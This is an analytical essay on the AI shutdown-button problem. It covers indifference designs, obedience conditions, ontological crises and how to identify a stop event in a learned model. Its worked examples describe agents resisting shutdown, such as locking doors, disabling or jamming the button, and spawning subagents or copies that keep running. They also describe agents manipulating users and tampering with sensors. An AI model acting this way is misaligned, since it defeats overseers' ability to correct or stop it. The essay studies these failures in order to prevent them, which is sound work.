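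The method suits this case because a wristband is meant to record the guest's age, which was settled before the robot did anything. But people often give a stop order because of what the robot is doing. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the policy counterfactual isn't useful if people are to have actual control over the agent.

### A person's attempt to press

If the trouble with a blocked button is that it frustrates the person trying to press it, designers can move the event back one link, from the press to the attempt. *Stop button*, a forum post about a causal approach to the problem, does this by defining the AI's utility as the sum of two counterfactual terms. The first applies if a person tries to press the button, and is high if the button goes down and the AI shuts down soon afterwards, perhaps within a minute. The second is the AI's ordinary utility if nobody tries.

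The AI gains nothing by discouraging attempts to press the button, because each part takes the person's choice as given. It loses the first part if it locks the button away, and the second if it presses the button itself for no reason. When it calculates the second part, it assumes the person has changed their mind, so it doesn't have to plan for somebody pushing a button that won't move. The AI therefore has a motive to keep the button within reach, which the 2015 agent and the two subagents lack.

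The motive can become excessive. A person might trip and die on the way to the button, so the AI would do better to watch people closely for signs that they want to press it, and then press it for them. It would also try to keep people alive, because a dead person can't try to press the button, and in the worst case it might do so in terrible conditions.

The designers also have to decide whose attempt counts. The original definition contrasts "a human" with "no human", which strictly means that the AI may run only if all of humanity agrees. They could instead name one person, or everyone nearby, but there might be nobody nearby when it matters. The post doesn't settle the question. It also considers a case in which aliens alter people's brains so that they want to press the button, and concludes that the AI would press it for them.

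A commenter raised a different objection. Suppose the AI starts doing something terrible, and seeing this makes people want to press the button to stop it. The utility function refers to an attempt that the designers imposed on the model from outside, so the AI might conclude that a real attempt doesn't count, and lock the doors.

The author replied that training would remove this behaviour. The AI would practise in simulations, some of which make people try to press the button, and it would score badly in those if it had locked the room. The simulations would also let the AI's harmful plans run for a while before making people try to press it, so these attempts would sometimes follow bad behaviour too. This answer is reasonable if the AI can't tell the simulations from reality. But people in the simulations are just as likely to try to press the button after good behaviour as after bad,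 and a capable agent might notice that real people's attempts depend on how it behaves.

The same commenter pointed out that the AI could disconnect the wires, press the button and then carry on with its ordinary goal, which would satisfy both parts of the utility function. *Stop button* does require the AI to shut down as well as the button to be pressed, but a new copy of the AI that isn't connected to the button would get round this too. *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, a later post, proposes rewarding the causal connection between what people want and what happens, instead of particular outcomes.

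### Requests and the judgement behind them

Carey and Everitt use separate variables for several links. Their model runs in this order:

D1 → H → D2 → S → U

D1 is the agent's first decision, H is the human's request, and D2 is the agent's decision whether to obey. S records whether the agent and any subagents have shut down, and U is the human's utility. For both H and S, zero means shutdown. One reason for separating D2 from S is that an agent may decide to obey but be unable to, because it has already built subagents that won't stop. Another is that a person may pull the plug, in which case H causes S directly, whatever the agent decides.

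With these variables, they can define obedience without mentioning a button:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

This means that if a person requested shutdown in any circumstances, the agent and its subagents would certainly shut down. A chatbot that closes its window when asked and then opens another to continue the conversation has not obeyed the request.

Obedience is useful only if people make the right requests. Carey and Everitt call people "vigilant" if they request shutdown whenever they should expect, given what they know, to be better off with the agent stopped. They call an agent "cautious" if shutting it down would leave people with an expected utility of at least zero. The second condition rules out an agent that makes itself so indispensable that nobody dares to switch it off.

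The three conditions together guarantee that people don't lose out on average. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks the agent to stop, and an obedient agent does. In all other cases, continuing is expected to be at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, which has a value of at least zero under the caution condition.

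Making an agent indifferent to the shutdown request doesn't ensure that people stay vigilant. To prove that indifference methods work, Carey and Everitt have to assume that an indifferent agent leaves people vigilant. A parcel robot that is indifferent to requests has no reason to hide a cracked shelf from its supervisor to avoid a stop, but it has no reason to report the shelf either. If the supervisor doesn't know about the shelf, no request will come.

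The designers could instead skip the request and use the judgement behind it, so that the robot stops whenever people would be better off if it did, but a robot can meet this condition while disobeying them. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they tell it, yet stops in exactly the right cases because it has worked out what they really want. If the users came to care only about being obeyed, its expected utility for them would fall to −1, whereas a chatbot that shut down would give them 0.

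The request therefore seems a better event than the judgement, because people can still use it to correct an agent that has misunderstood them. *Stop button* gives a reason to prefer the attempt to press the button over the press itself. In practice, the request and the attempt are nearly the same event, a deliberate act that people can perform and the agent can recognise. The design also has to make the agent value the equipment that turns this act into a halt, which the 2015 formula doesn't do. People also need some other way to find out when they should act. Carey and Everitt suggest AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, and tools that inspect an AI's internal workings for signs of lying.

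### What counts as having shut down

The designers must define the shutdown outcome separately, and they can get it wrong even if they choose the trigger event well. Because the compensation term cancels whatever the robot expects from U_S, the two branches balance even if U_S rewards the wrong kind of stop. The robot would leave the button alone, but when somebody pressed it, the robot would do something the designers never intended.

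Soares and colleagues first define shutdown by marking some of the agent's possible last actions as shutdowns. U_S is high for those actions and low for all others. This isn't enough once the agent can build other agents, because the original hardware may switch off while a successor keeps running. U_S therefore also has to depend on the agent's first action.

Soares and colleagues can imagine a clear outcome for a program on a single computer that has had little contact with the outside world: it saves its state to disk and turns off the power. Arbital describes the goal similarly. But Soares and colleagues then consider an agent that has started constructing a building. If it immediately stops controlling its heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down everything it has built, parts of it must stay active for hours or days. Telling it to dispose of dangerous materials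 is also risky, because it might follow the instruction literally and still do harm.

They see a similar problem with making sure that new machines obey the button. If the agent must ensure this no matter what, it may use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. If it weighs those resources against the value of checking, somebody has to decide what that value is.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, are more optimistic. They propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would get it to work by keeping shutdown out of its reach until it has done its tasks. One advantage they claim is that shutdown is easy to put into words, especially compared with a goal such as human flourishing. A designer could define it as the AI's computing use falling below a threshold. In training, the AI could receive a large reward each time it pressed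 a shutdown button.

They also describe how this could go wrong. The AI might learn to care about the button instead of shutting down, and so have a reason to disable the button and then press it. It might also adopt strange ideas about what counts as ceasing to exist. For example, if it decided that it was identical with all its copies, it might try to destroy the whole world to make sure they had all stopped.

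The comparison with human flourishing is fair, but it is a low bar. Suppose the parcel robot has sent out three delivery drones, and the designers define shutdown as the robot's own computer falling below a threshold. The robot can meet that definition in a second while the drones keep flying. *Stop button* describes a much worse case, in which an AI obeys the button and its drones go on to kill everyone. The AI's utility function gives that outcome a high score on both parts.

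Goldstein and Robinson expect that an AI which wants to shut down would design safe subagents, because it would face the same risks in building them as people face in building it. That may hold while the AI still needs the subagents to finish its tasks. But once it is about to shut down, an AI that cares only about its own computing use has no obvious reason to care what they do next.

Carey and Everitt avoid part of this difficulty by including subagents in S, but still treat the definition of shutdown as an open problem. They point out that switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and that switching off one that has handed its work to other agents could achieve nothing. Ideally, they write, the agent should stop influencing the world and "responsibly return control back to the user". A responsible handover of an electricity network might take hours, and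 the agent would have to keep acting during that time.

The parcel robot's designers could write out the steps: set down the load, apply the brakes, recall the drones, then cut the motors. They can do this because they know what the robot can start. The builders of a more capable agent may not know this, in which case they can't be sure any such list is complete.

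## What happens to the event when the agent revises its categories?

So far, the robot's model of the warehouse has always contained a button, a transmitter and a press, though it could be wrong about how often the radio loses signals. A robot that learns may replace this model with a better one that divides up the warehouse differently, but the designers wrote the modelled event in the old model's terms.

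*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things and categories a model uses to describe the world. The agent's utility function assigns a number to every state of the old model but none to the different states of the new one, so the agent can't rank its plans until it has translated the function. In De Blanc's example, an agent that learned classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. The temperature depends on the movement of atoms, but the agent's new quantum model may not include atoms at all. The wiki page *Ontological Crisis* gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild their goals.

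Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* predicts that an agent will find a more efficient way of representing familiar things well before it discovers new physics, and that this will have the same effect.

Some modelled events are unaffected when the agent revises its categories. De Blanc points out that a utility function defined only on what the agent senses stays well defined, because a new model doesn't change the possible sensor readings. The set Press in the 2015 formula is also defined on what the agent senses. De Blanc still finds this approach unsatisfactory, because builders care about the world, and a signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. If the designers instead specify a hidden event, such as the press itself or the attempt to press, a new model can change what counts as that event.

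### A map between two models

De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces a sensor reading. Both the transition and the reading can be random. A table T of transition probabilities for each action and a single table A of reading probabilities describe the model completely.

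Call the old model 0 and the new model 1. The translation has four steps:

1. Set up a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a second map φ⁻¹ in the other direction. They don't have to be exact inverses.
2. Test how well each model can stand in for the other. To predict an action in the new model, translate the starting state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. Then do the reverse, and compare the predicted sensor readings too.
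3. Measure each mismatch by its Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is zero when two distributions agree, and it grows as the approximate one gives less probability to what the true one makes likely. Choose the two maps that give the smallest total.
4. Give each new state the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it.

In symbols, the search tries to bring these as close together as possible, with the transition conditions applying to every action:

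φ⁻¹ T₀ φ ≈ T₁ and φ T₁ φ⁻¹ ≈ T₀

A₀ φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀

The names of the states play no part. A state called "button pressed" in both models gets no help from its label.

De Blanc tests the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four locations, can step left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting values and found several local optima. The best result for φ was:

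| Old location | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new right end gets a utility of 1 and every other location gets 0, which is what most people would expect.

De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, but the middle of the new corridor maps back to itself with a probability of only 0.276. The example works well partly because the goal is at an end of the corridor, where the agent's sensors identify the location. If the goal had been the old location 2, the new middle location would have been assigned about half of that location's value.

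De Blanc admits that the method is ad hoc, covers only finite models and takes too much computation for large ones. It also leaves open what to do when the agent gets new sensors or motors, when the two models use different time steps, or when a model is continuous. Readers raised doubts in a forum thread, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One thought it premature to look for specific algorithms while so many philosophical questions remained open. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, whose value depends on the order of the two distributions.

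### The press splits into two kinds of stop

The designers can translate an event the same way they would a utility. Each new state gets the average of the event's old indicator values, weighted by φ.

Suppose the robot's old model had a single category, "stop", which covered 20% of shifts. The new model separates presses of the red button (15%) from commands the supervisor sends from the office (5%). If both produce the same radio reading and lead to the same halted state, φ assigns both wholly to the old category, and both count as the event. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends the same default, that Y takes over X's role if X turns out to consist of Y.

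The designers still have to recalculate the compensation. Suppose an undisturbed shift is worth 100, a halt after a press is worth 10 under U_S, and a halt after an office command is worth 18 because the robot has time to park. The old model forecast only the average, 12, so the old compensation was 88. With that compensation, a shift with a press is now worth 98 and one with an office command is worth 106, so the robot would have a reason to provoke office commands. If the designers recalculate the term for each first action using the new model's forecasts, this motive disappears.

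De Blanc's method fails if the office command arrives as a text message, because no state in the old model could produce that reading. The divergence is then infinite for every possible map, so the search cannot rank one map above another.

A partial match can be just as bad. Suppose φ assigned the office command half to "stop" and half to ordinary work, like the middle of the corridor. If the robot has 100 parcels left when the command arrives, and would deliver none of them if it halted, it compares half of 100 with half of 10 and keeps working. It would halt only if φ gave "stop" a weight above about 0.91.

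Alternatively, the revised category might cover only physical presses. If an office command cuts the power and leaves a shift worth 10 parcels, that shift then counts as one without a press, and the average over such shifts falls to 94.7. The robot would then give up as much as 5.3 parcels to jam the line from the office.

*Reward splintering for AI design* describes the same danger using the example of happiness. If people decide that somebody with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories, lacks "true happiness", an AI told to maximise true happiness may now sacrifice that person's happiness to other goals. Likewise, a robot that puts office commands in a new category gains a reason to prevent them.

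More facts about the warehouse won't settle where the boundary belongs. Arbital compares such questions to whether a chimpanzee is a person, which can stay open even when everyone agrees about chimpanzees' brains and abilities. Theorists have themselves moved the boundary of the shutdown event. Thornley's version of the shutdown problem refers to a button, but Thorstad replaces the button with a "shutdown request", which need not come through one and so would include office commands.

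It would help if the robot could at least detect when a category's boundary has become unclear, and *Technical model refinement formalism* offers a definition that could serve as a test. A new model refines an old one if it covers all the old situations and predicts them at least as well. A category "splinters" if there is no unique natural way to extend its indicator function to the new model. In the old warehouse, every stop was a button press, a radio signal and a deliberate order. Definitions based on any one of these classify every old shift the same way, but they give different answers once the office can send text messages. The robot could treat that difference as a reason to ask its designers. The paper leaves open what makes an extension "natural", though, so the designers would have to supply their own standard.

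### A press and a power failure merge

A new model can also be coarser than the old one. If the button is wired to the motors again, a press and a power failure look alike to the robot. A simpler model with one state for both may then predict the robot's readings as well as the old one.

In the old model, a press ended 20% of shifts and a power failure 5%, and either left the shift worth 10. The average over shifts without a press was therefore 94.4, and the compensation was 84.4. The robot would have given up 5.6 parcels to prevent power failures and nothing to prevent presses. In the new model, a single state, "halted from outside", covers 25% of shifts. The robot's motives depend on how much of that state counts as a press:

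| Share that counts as a press | Value of a halted shift with the old compensation | Most the robot would pay to prevent all halts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 22.5 |
| 0.53 | 55 | 11.3 |
| 0.8 | 77.5 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 94.4 | 1.4 |

At the true share of 0.8, the robot is exactly as motivated to prevent halts as it was to prevent power failures, but it can no longer target power failures alone. It would give up 5.6 parcels for a backup battery, even one that kept the motors running after a press.

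De Blanc's criterion gives 0.53 if each step of the model is one shift and a halted robot stays halted. The criterion adds up the mismatches for all states with equal weight, so the rare power failure affects the map almost as much as the common press. The robot then overestimates the share of power failures and has twice as strong a reason to prevent halts.

The designers could count the whole state as a press and recalculate the compensation, which would bring every halted shift up to 100. The term would then also compensate the robot for power failures. The robot would lose its reason to disable the button's wire, but also its reason to keep its motors powered.

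No translation can restore a distinction that the new model lacks. The designers could instead forbid the merger. In its formal treatment of indifference, Arbital describes each outcome as the state of the switch together with the state of everything else. A robot built on that plan could revise how it represents everything else but would always have a separate entry for the switch. The designers would still have to keep that entry matched to the real switch, which is difficult when the robot learns its model from data.

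### The button disappears

Now suppose an upgrade spreads the robot's controller over forty programs on several machines. The supervisor can stop each program with a typed command, and nobody has connected the red button to anything. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong describes cases like this, where the concepts behind a goal break down. One example is the ether, which physicists once thought filled space.

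De Blanc's map cannot represent the button's disappearance. The probabilities for each new state must add up to one, so φ has to match every new state with some mixture of old ones. The new state most like "button pressed" might be a quiet night when all forty programs are waiting for orders. The old compensation would then apply to quiet nights. Meanwhile, a supervisor stopping the programs one at a time might look to the robot more like part of an ordinary shift than a button press. The map in *Technical model refinement formalism* has to cover only some of the new situations, but the designers would still need to decide what the robot should do in the others.

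If no state in the revised model counts as the shutdown event, the probability of a press is zero. The expected shutdown utility given a press is then undefined, so the compensation doesn't apply to any outcome and the robot just maximises parcels. If supervisors stop its programs in a fifth of shifts and leave those shifts worth 10 parcels, it would give up as many as 18 parcels to prevent the stops, the same as it would with no compensation.

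Forcing an agent to keep its old categories can lead to stranger behaviour. Arbital describes an agent that wants diamonds and can represent only universes built from classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it concludes that a giant computer built from classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its camera, so it tries to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer. Similarly, a robot whose every hypothesis had to include a red button might believe in a hidden button and be indifferent to that one.

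*Rescuing the utility function* considers a person who values warmth and believes that heat is a fluid called caloric. On learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles, the person could stop valuing warmth, or look for whatever most resembles caloric, perhaps electricity. A third option is to go back to the feeling of warmth that came before the false theory and attach it to moving particles. The Arbital article describes this last option as the most appealing when a value formed around a factual mistake.

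For the missing button, the nearest substitute might be the command that stops one of the forty programs. It would be better to ask why the designers wanted a button, which was so that people could stop the robot, but the robot's utility function doesn't contain that reason. A person whose theory of heat changes can still rely on the feeling of warmth that came before any theory, but the robot has only the modelled event. The designers would therefore have to choose the event again themselves. Arbital suggests a useful exercise, which is to imagine having known the facts all along. Designers who had always known about the forty programs would probably have named an order to stop all of them.

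### Armstrong's refinement lemma

Some category changes are harmless. Armstrong's 2010 design balances the two outcomes of a chance event X among worlds with the same history up to X, but an agent may not yet be able to tell some of those histories apart. Armstrong proves that the agent can start with one compensation for a coarse group of histories and refine it later without upsetting the balance for the group as a whole.

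For example, suppose X = 1 has a probability of 0.2 and half of all mornings are wet:

| | Dry | Wet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility if X = 0 | 120 | 80 | 100 |
| Utility if X = 1, before compensation | 14 | 6 | 10 |
| Utility if X = 1, with a single compensation of 90 | 104 | 96 | 100 |
| Utility if X = 1, with compensations of 106 and 74 | 120 | 80 | 100 |

A robot that can't tell wet mornings from dry ones adds a compensation of 90. Once it can, it adds 106 on dry mornings and 74 on wet ones, and the average stays at 100. It has to make this change because, if it still added 90, it would prefer X = 0 on any morning it knew to be dry.

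The proof relies on X having the same probability after every history. Wet mornings are then equally common in worlds where X = 1 and worlds where X = 0. If the two branches match on wet mornings and on dry ones, their overall averages must also match.

A supervisor's press doesn't meet this condition. Suppose the supervisor presses the button on 10% of dry mornings and 30% of wet ones, which is still 20% overall. The separate compensations still balance each kind of morning. But wet mornings now make up three quarters of the shifts with a press and fewer than half of those without, so the averages are 90 with a press and 102.5 without. Armstrong's rough check, which compares these averages, would raise a false alarm.

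The lemma also assumes that X is fixed. It lets the agent divide worlds more finely according to what happened before X, but not move a world from X = 0 to X = 1. A robot moves worlds in this way when it starts counting office commands as presses. In the split case, this raises the probability of the event from 0.15 to 0.2 and the robot's value from 94.7 to 100. The lemma therefore doesn't apply when the robot adopts new categories for stops, although it does apply to new categories for the weather.

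This gives more weight to Armstrong's warning that letting the AI sort the possible worlds is risky, especially while the AI is still improving itself and its view of the world. To keep the compensation in place, Armstrong suggests coding it as a separate filter that designers can easily verify. A utility function that already includes the compensation passes through the filter unchanged, so designers can test whether the AI has kept it.

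Neither the filter nor the comparison of averages would detect a change in the event's boundary, because both would sort worlds by the AI's current categories. If the robot no longer classed office commands as presses, its utility function could still pass both tests. If the button had disappeared from its model, X would not occur in any world. The filter does not apply to such worlds, so even a utility function that only counted parcels would pass.

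### Asking the designers

A robot that is unsure how to translate the event into its new model could ask its programmers. Arbital objects that the robot would first have to find them in that model. If the old model defined programmers in terms of carbon atoms and the new one contains only quantum fields, the robot has the same problem with "programmer" that it had with "press".

A commenter on the page replies that this difficulty comes from writing definitions directly into a particular ontology. If an agent learned what a programmer is from what it perceived, it could use the same process to relearn the category under a new theory. It might not even need to, since its beliefs about what the word refers to would change along with its beliefs about physics. This seems a good answer for broad concepts that the agent encounters every day, but it is weaker for the stop button, because presses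 may be rare and the old examples may not show whether a new kind of command should count.

According to Arbital, nobody has yet proposed a formula for carrying a utility function across such a change. But it suggests that the problem may be avoidable in practice if programmers can review changes to the model fast enough, or if routine changes leave certain levels of the model intact. For example, the parcel robot could be free to revise how it models wheels, routes and radio waves, but a person would have to approve any change to "supervisor", "button" or "stop order".

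## Why is it hard to point at the event in a learned model?

A person can approve changes to "supervisor", "button" and "stop order" only if somebody can find those entries in the robot's model. This was easy in the three-step model because the designers wrote the entries themselves. An agent that learns its model from data has internal variables that nobody has labelled.

Suppose the parcel robot's model is a neural network that summarises the current state of the warehouse in 500 numbers. The designers train it to predict the next camera image, wheel reading and radio signal. One of the 500 numbers might represent whether somebody has pressed the red button, or thirty of them might share that information. The network might even predict well without registering presses at all, since a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of its environment, as *An Introduction to World Models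 for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. The indifference formula still needs an event, so the designers have to find one among these numbers.

### Utility defined on a learned model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed defining an agent's utility on a model that the agent learns from its observations and actions, to remove its incentive to tamper with its own sensors. This extended an approach already used for agents with preprogrammed models.

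*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) later formalises the argument. It separates the inner state of the world from a "self-delusion", which changes what the agent perceives. If utility depends only on the inner state, the agent gains nothing by deluding itself. An agent that maximises a reward signal, by contrast, does best under a delusion that fixes the signal at its maximum. Hibbard considers the original proposal different in spirit, but both versions base utility on the modelled state of the world.

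For the parcel robot, the inner state would include whether somebody pressed the button, and a delusion might be a blocked receiver. But the formal argument assumes a state that is already divided into two parts. In a learned model, somebody has to find the part that represents the press.

Hibbard proposes giving the agent a specification to match against its learned model. The designers might describe a red disc, mounted on a pillar, that moves inwards when a hand touches it. If nothing in the model fits the description, the agent either fails or keeps searching. Hibbard accepts that any such definition must rest on assumptions about the environment.

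If the search fails, the designers at least have a chance to notice the problem. It is worse if the specification matches the wrong thing, such as a variable that responds to any hand near the pillar. The robot would then stop whenever a cleaner wiped the pillar.

### The pointers problem

In 2020, John Wentworth described a more general version of this difficulty, called the pointers problem. He starts from the claim that people care about latent variables in their own world models, such as somebody else's happiness, which nobody can observe directly. A short summary, *the pointers problem distilled*, adds that people would still value happy beings even if their own beliefs about quantum physics turned out to be entirely wrong.

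The problem is finding which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the ones people care about. Wentworth's definition includes the words "if any" because there may be no match. A wiki entry, *the pointers problem*, gives the example that a model containing a chair is useful only if some function links that chair to a real one.

A learned model may have no variable that matches the event, because latent variables are partly a matter of convenience. Suppose the robot gets five readings when somebody presses the button: a hand on camera, a click, a voltage, a radio signal and a line in a log. One model could link every reading to every other, which takes ten links. Another could add a hidden variable, "press", and link each reading only to that variable, which takes five. The two models can make identical predictions about the readings, but only the second contains a press.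 *the pointers problem distilled* makes the same point about depression, which people use as a single variable to explain a cluster of symptoms. An AI might model the symptoms accurately without that variable.

Several difficulties go under the name of the pointers problem, and solving one need not solve the others:

- People can't fully work out what they value, so it is unclear what a better judgement of it would be.
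- Designers may want to refer to something without describing it completely, as in "whatever the supervisor means by a stop order".
- The data may fit many different answers.
- The AI's categories may contain nothing that corresponds to the thing people care about.
- The AI may tamper with its evidence, or manipulate the people who provide it.

The indifference method deliberately makes the robot's treatment of the button depend on a single variable, so a bad match for that variable affects everything the method was meant to achieve. The objection that losing a latent variable does little harm seems right about people, but it doesn't apply to this robot. People who stop believing in ghosts still protect their families, because most of their motives never depended on ghosts.

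If designers judge an AI only by its outputs, they can't tell whether it has learned the intended concept or has learned to predict their feedback. They would still have to find out which it has learned even if, as a different objection suggests, they didn't point at anything and instead trained the AI until it cared about the right thing, in whatever form its own categories allow.

### Is a button press an easier target than human values?

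The designers can press the button a thousand times, leave it alone a thousand times and label every recording correctly, but nobody can do that for human flourishing. Two people watching the button will nearly always agree, without long reflection, about whether somebody pressed it. Values are harder to infer, even from plenty of behaviour. Armstrong has shown that a person's behaviour is also consistent with seriously wrong accounts of their values, including accounts that reverse them, and that preferring simple accounts doesn't rule these out.

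However, a deliberate request or an attempt to press the button seemed a better event to name than the button's movement. Such an event is harder to find in a learned model, because whether an act was deliberate depends on intent, which, like happiness, is a latent variable in another person's mind.

Presses may also be too rare for the network to learn much about them. If 200 out of a million camera images show a press, a network that gets only those images wrong is still right 99.98% of the time. The designers can stage more presses, but staged presses tend to resemble one another, so a variable that matches the labels for them may still be wrong in other cases.

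On balance, a press is the easier target while the robot works under its training conditions. The advantage shrinks when those conditions change, because things that always accompanied a press in training may no longer do so.

### A finger, a voltage and a log entry

Suppose that pressing the button closes a circuit, and the voltage on the wire makes a computer add a log entry. The designers record 1,000 training shifts. In 200 of them, a finger pushes the button, the voltage rises and the computer adds a log entry. In the other 800, none of these happens.

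The robot's model learns a variable Z that is 1 in the 200 shifts and 0 in the 800. One variable is enough, because it predicts the finger, the voltage and the log equally well. The designers check Z against their records, find it right every time, and use it as the modelled event.

But Z might track the finger, the voltage or the log. All three explanations fit every training shift equally well, so more shifts of the same kind can't change their relative odds.

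Three yes-or-no facts can combine in eight ways, but only two of those combinations occur in the training shifts. Z could be 0 or 1 in each of the other six, so 2⁶ = 64 different rules for Z fit the data perfectly. One of these rules sets Z to 1 when at least two of the three facts hold.

The explanations come apart only when something unusual happens. In the table, each column gives the value of Z if it tracks that fact alone:

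| What happens | Finger | Voltage | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary press | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No press | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Somebody cuts the wire, and the supervisor then presses | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The supervisor presses, and somebody deletes the log entry | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A short circuit raises the voltage | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Somebody forges a log entry | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If someone cuts the wire, the robot registers the press only when Z tracks the finger. If someone forges a log entry, a robot whose Z tracks the log will stop even though nobody asked it to.

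The mistake also affects the robot's motives. Suppose Z tracks the log, but the voltage is what cuts the power to the motors. After a software update, the computer fails to log one press in ten. The robot would then give up as much as 2.2 parcels to prevent presses, like the robot with the faulty radio. During training, the computer logged every press and the robot was exactly indifferent to them, so no test on the training shifts could have revealed the problem.

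A preference for simple explanations might make this harder. Recognising a finger takes a lot of image processing, whereas a log entry is a line of text. The simplest rule for Z may therefore be the one that uses the log entry, even though it is furthest from the person at the button.

Timing could rule out some explanations, since the finger moves slightly before the log changes. If Z changes only after the log entry appears, it probably doesn't track the finger. If Z changes as soon as the finger moves, it might still be a prediction of the log entry. The designers would have to check what Z did when the expected entry failed to appear.

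The difficulty remains even with a better network. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planner then looks for actions that lead to good-looking predictions. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. An accurate model may well contain information about the tampering, but the predicted images don't reveal it. Similarly, a larger network in the parcel robot might represent the finger, the voltage and the log separately, but the designers could still attach the compensation to the variable for the log because it matched their records perfectly.

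### A theorem about hidden variables

The finger, the voltage and the log are hard to separate because they always change together. A model can also mix up unrelated factors. A representation is "disentangled" if a change in a single underlying factor changes a single learned variable. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) proves that observations alone can't rule out such mixing.

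The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. There are at least two hidden variables, z = (z₁, …, z_d), with d > 1.
2. They are independent and have a probability density, so that p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d).
3. The learner sees samples of an observation x, whose distribution depends on z, but never sees z itself.

There are then infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the possible values of z to the same set of values, for which:

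P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u), for every u

∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for every i and j

The first line means the new variables f(z) have the same distribution as the old ones. The second means every new variable depends on every old one. A model built on f(z) can produce the same distribution of observations as a model built on z. Observations alone can't determine which model is right, and a learned representation that is disentangled with respect to one is entangled with respect to the other.

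For example, let z₁ be the pressure on the button and z₂ the weight of the parcel on the robot. Suppose they are independent and, on suitable scales, both follow the standard normal distribution. Then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and follow the same distribution. A model that uses these two variables predicts the robot's readings just as well as one that uses pressure and weight. But if the designers mistook the first variable for pressure on the button, a heavy parcel would raise it as much as a firm push. Locatello and colleagues note that the theorem also holds for distributions without the rotational symmetry of this example, such as uniform ones.

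The theorem doesn't cover the finger, the voltage and the log, because they are yes-or-no facts and completely dependent on one another. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for dependent variables but don't prove it. Even without the theorem, counting the 64 rules is enough to show that the training shifts can't determine what Z tracks.

The theorem also concerns arbitrary ways of generating data, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have a structure that leads some learning methods to the right variables. Locatello and colleagues looked for signs of this by training more than 14,000 models, using six methods on eight data sets. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels, and random starting values and tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.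 All six methods were variants of one type of network, so the experiment is only weak evidence about the very different systems of 2026. The theorem applies to any method, but it doesn't take into account the parcel robot's ability to act on its surroundings or its designers' ability to label examples.

### What capable agents must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason for hope. It proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of long-term goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and shows how to extract that model from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent.

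The method gives the agent a series of either-or goals. For the parcel robot, the designers might set a goal that involves 100 radio tests. The robot succeeds if it turns left first and then at most 85 signals get through, or if it turns right first and then more than 85 get through. A capable robot will usually choose the turn that matches the more likely result. The designers can estimate the probability that a signal gets through by repeating this with different thresholds.

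If P is the true probability of a transition from one state to another after a given action, the error in the estimate is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of consecutive subgoals the agent can handle, and δ limits how far its chance of success falls short of the best possible. If P is 0.9 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.045 when n is 101, and at most 0.014 when n is 1,001. Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

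The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times P. A robot could meet these conditions without having learned that the transition ever happens. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not have to learn some low-probability transitions, and at many workplaces a press of the stop button would be one of them.

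The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state of the environment. The states already have names, and the method estimates the probabilities of moving between them. It doesn't identify which internal variable represents which state. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about latent variables if it could see only part of its environment. They add that the theorem shows a model exists in the agent's policy, but not how the agent uses it.

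Even with full observation, the extracted model may not contain the causal facts that matter for the button. If the finger moves and the voltage rises within the same time step, the transition probabilities fit both a model in which the finger movement causes the voltage rise and one in which the reverse is true. The difference matters once somebody cuts the wire. An agent can pursue its goals perfectly under existing conditions without knowing which causes which, but it would need to know this to adapt to a wide range of changed conditions.

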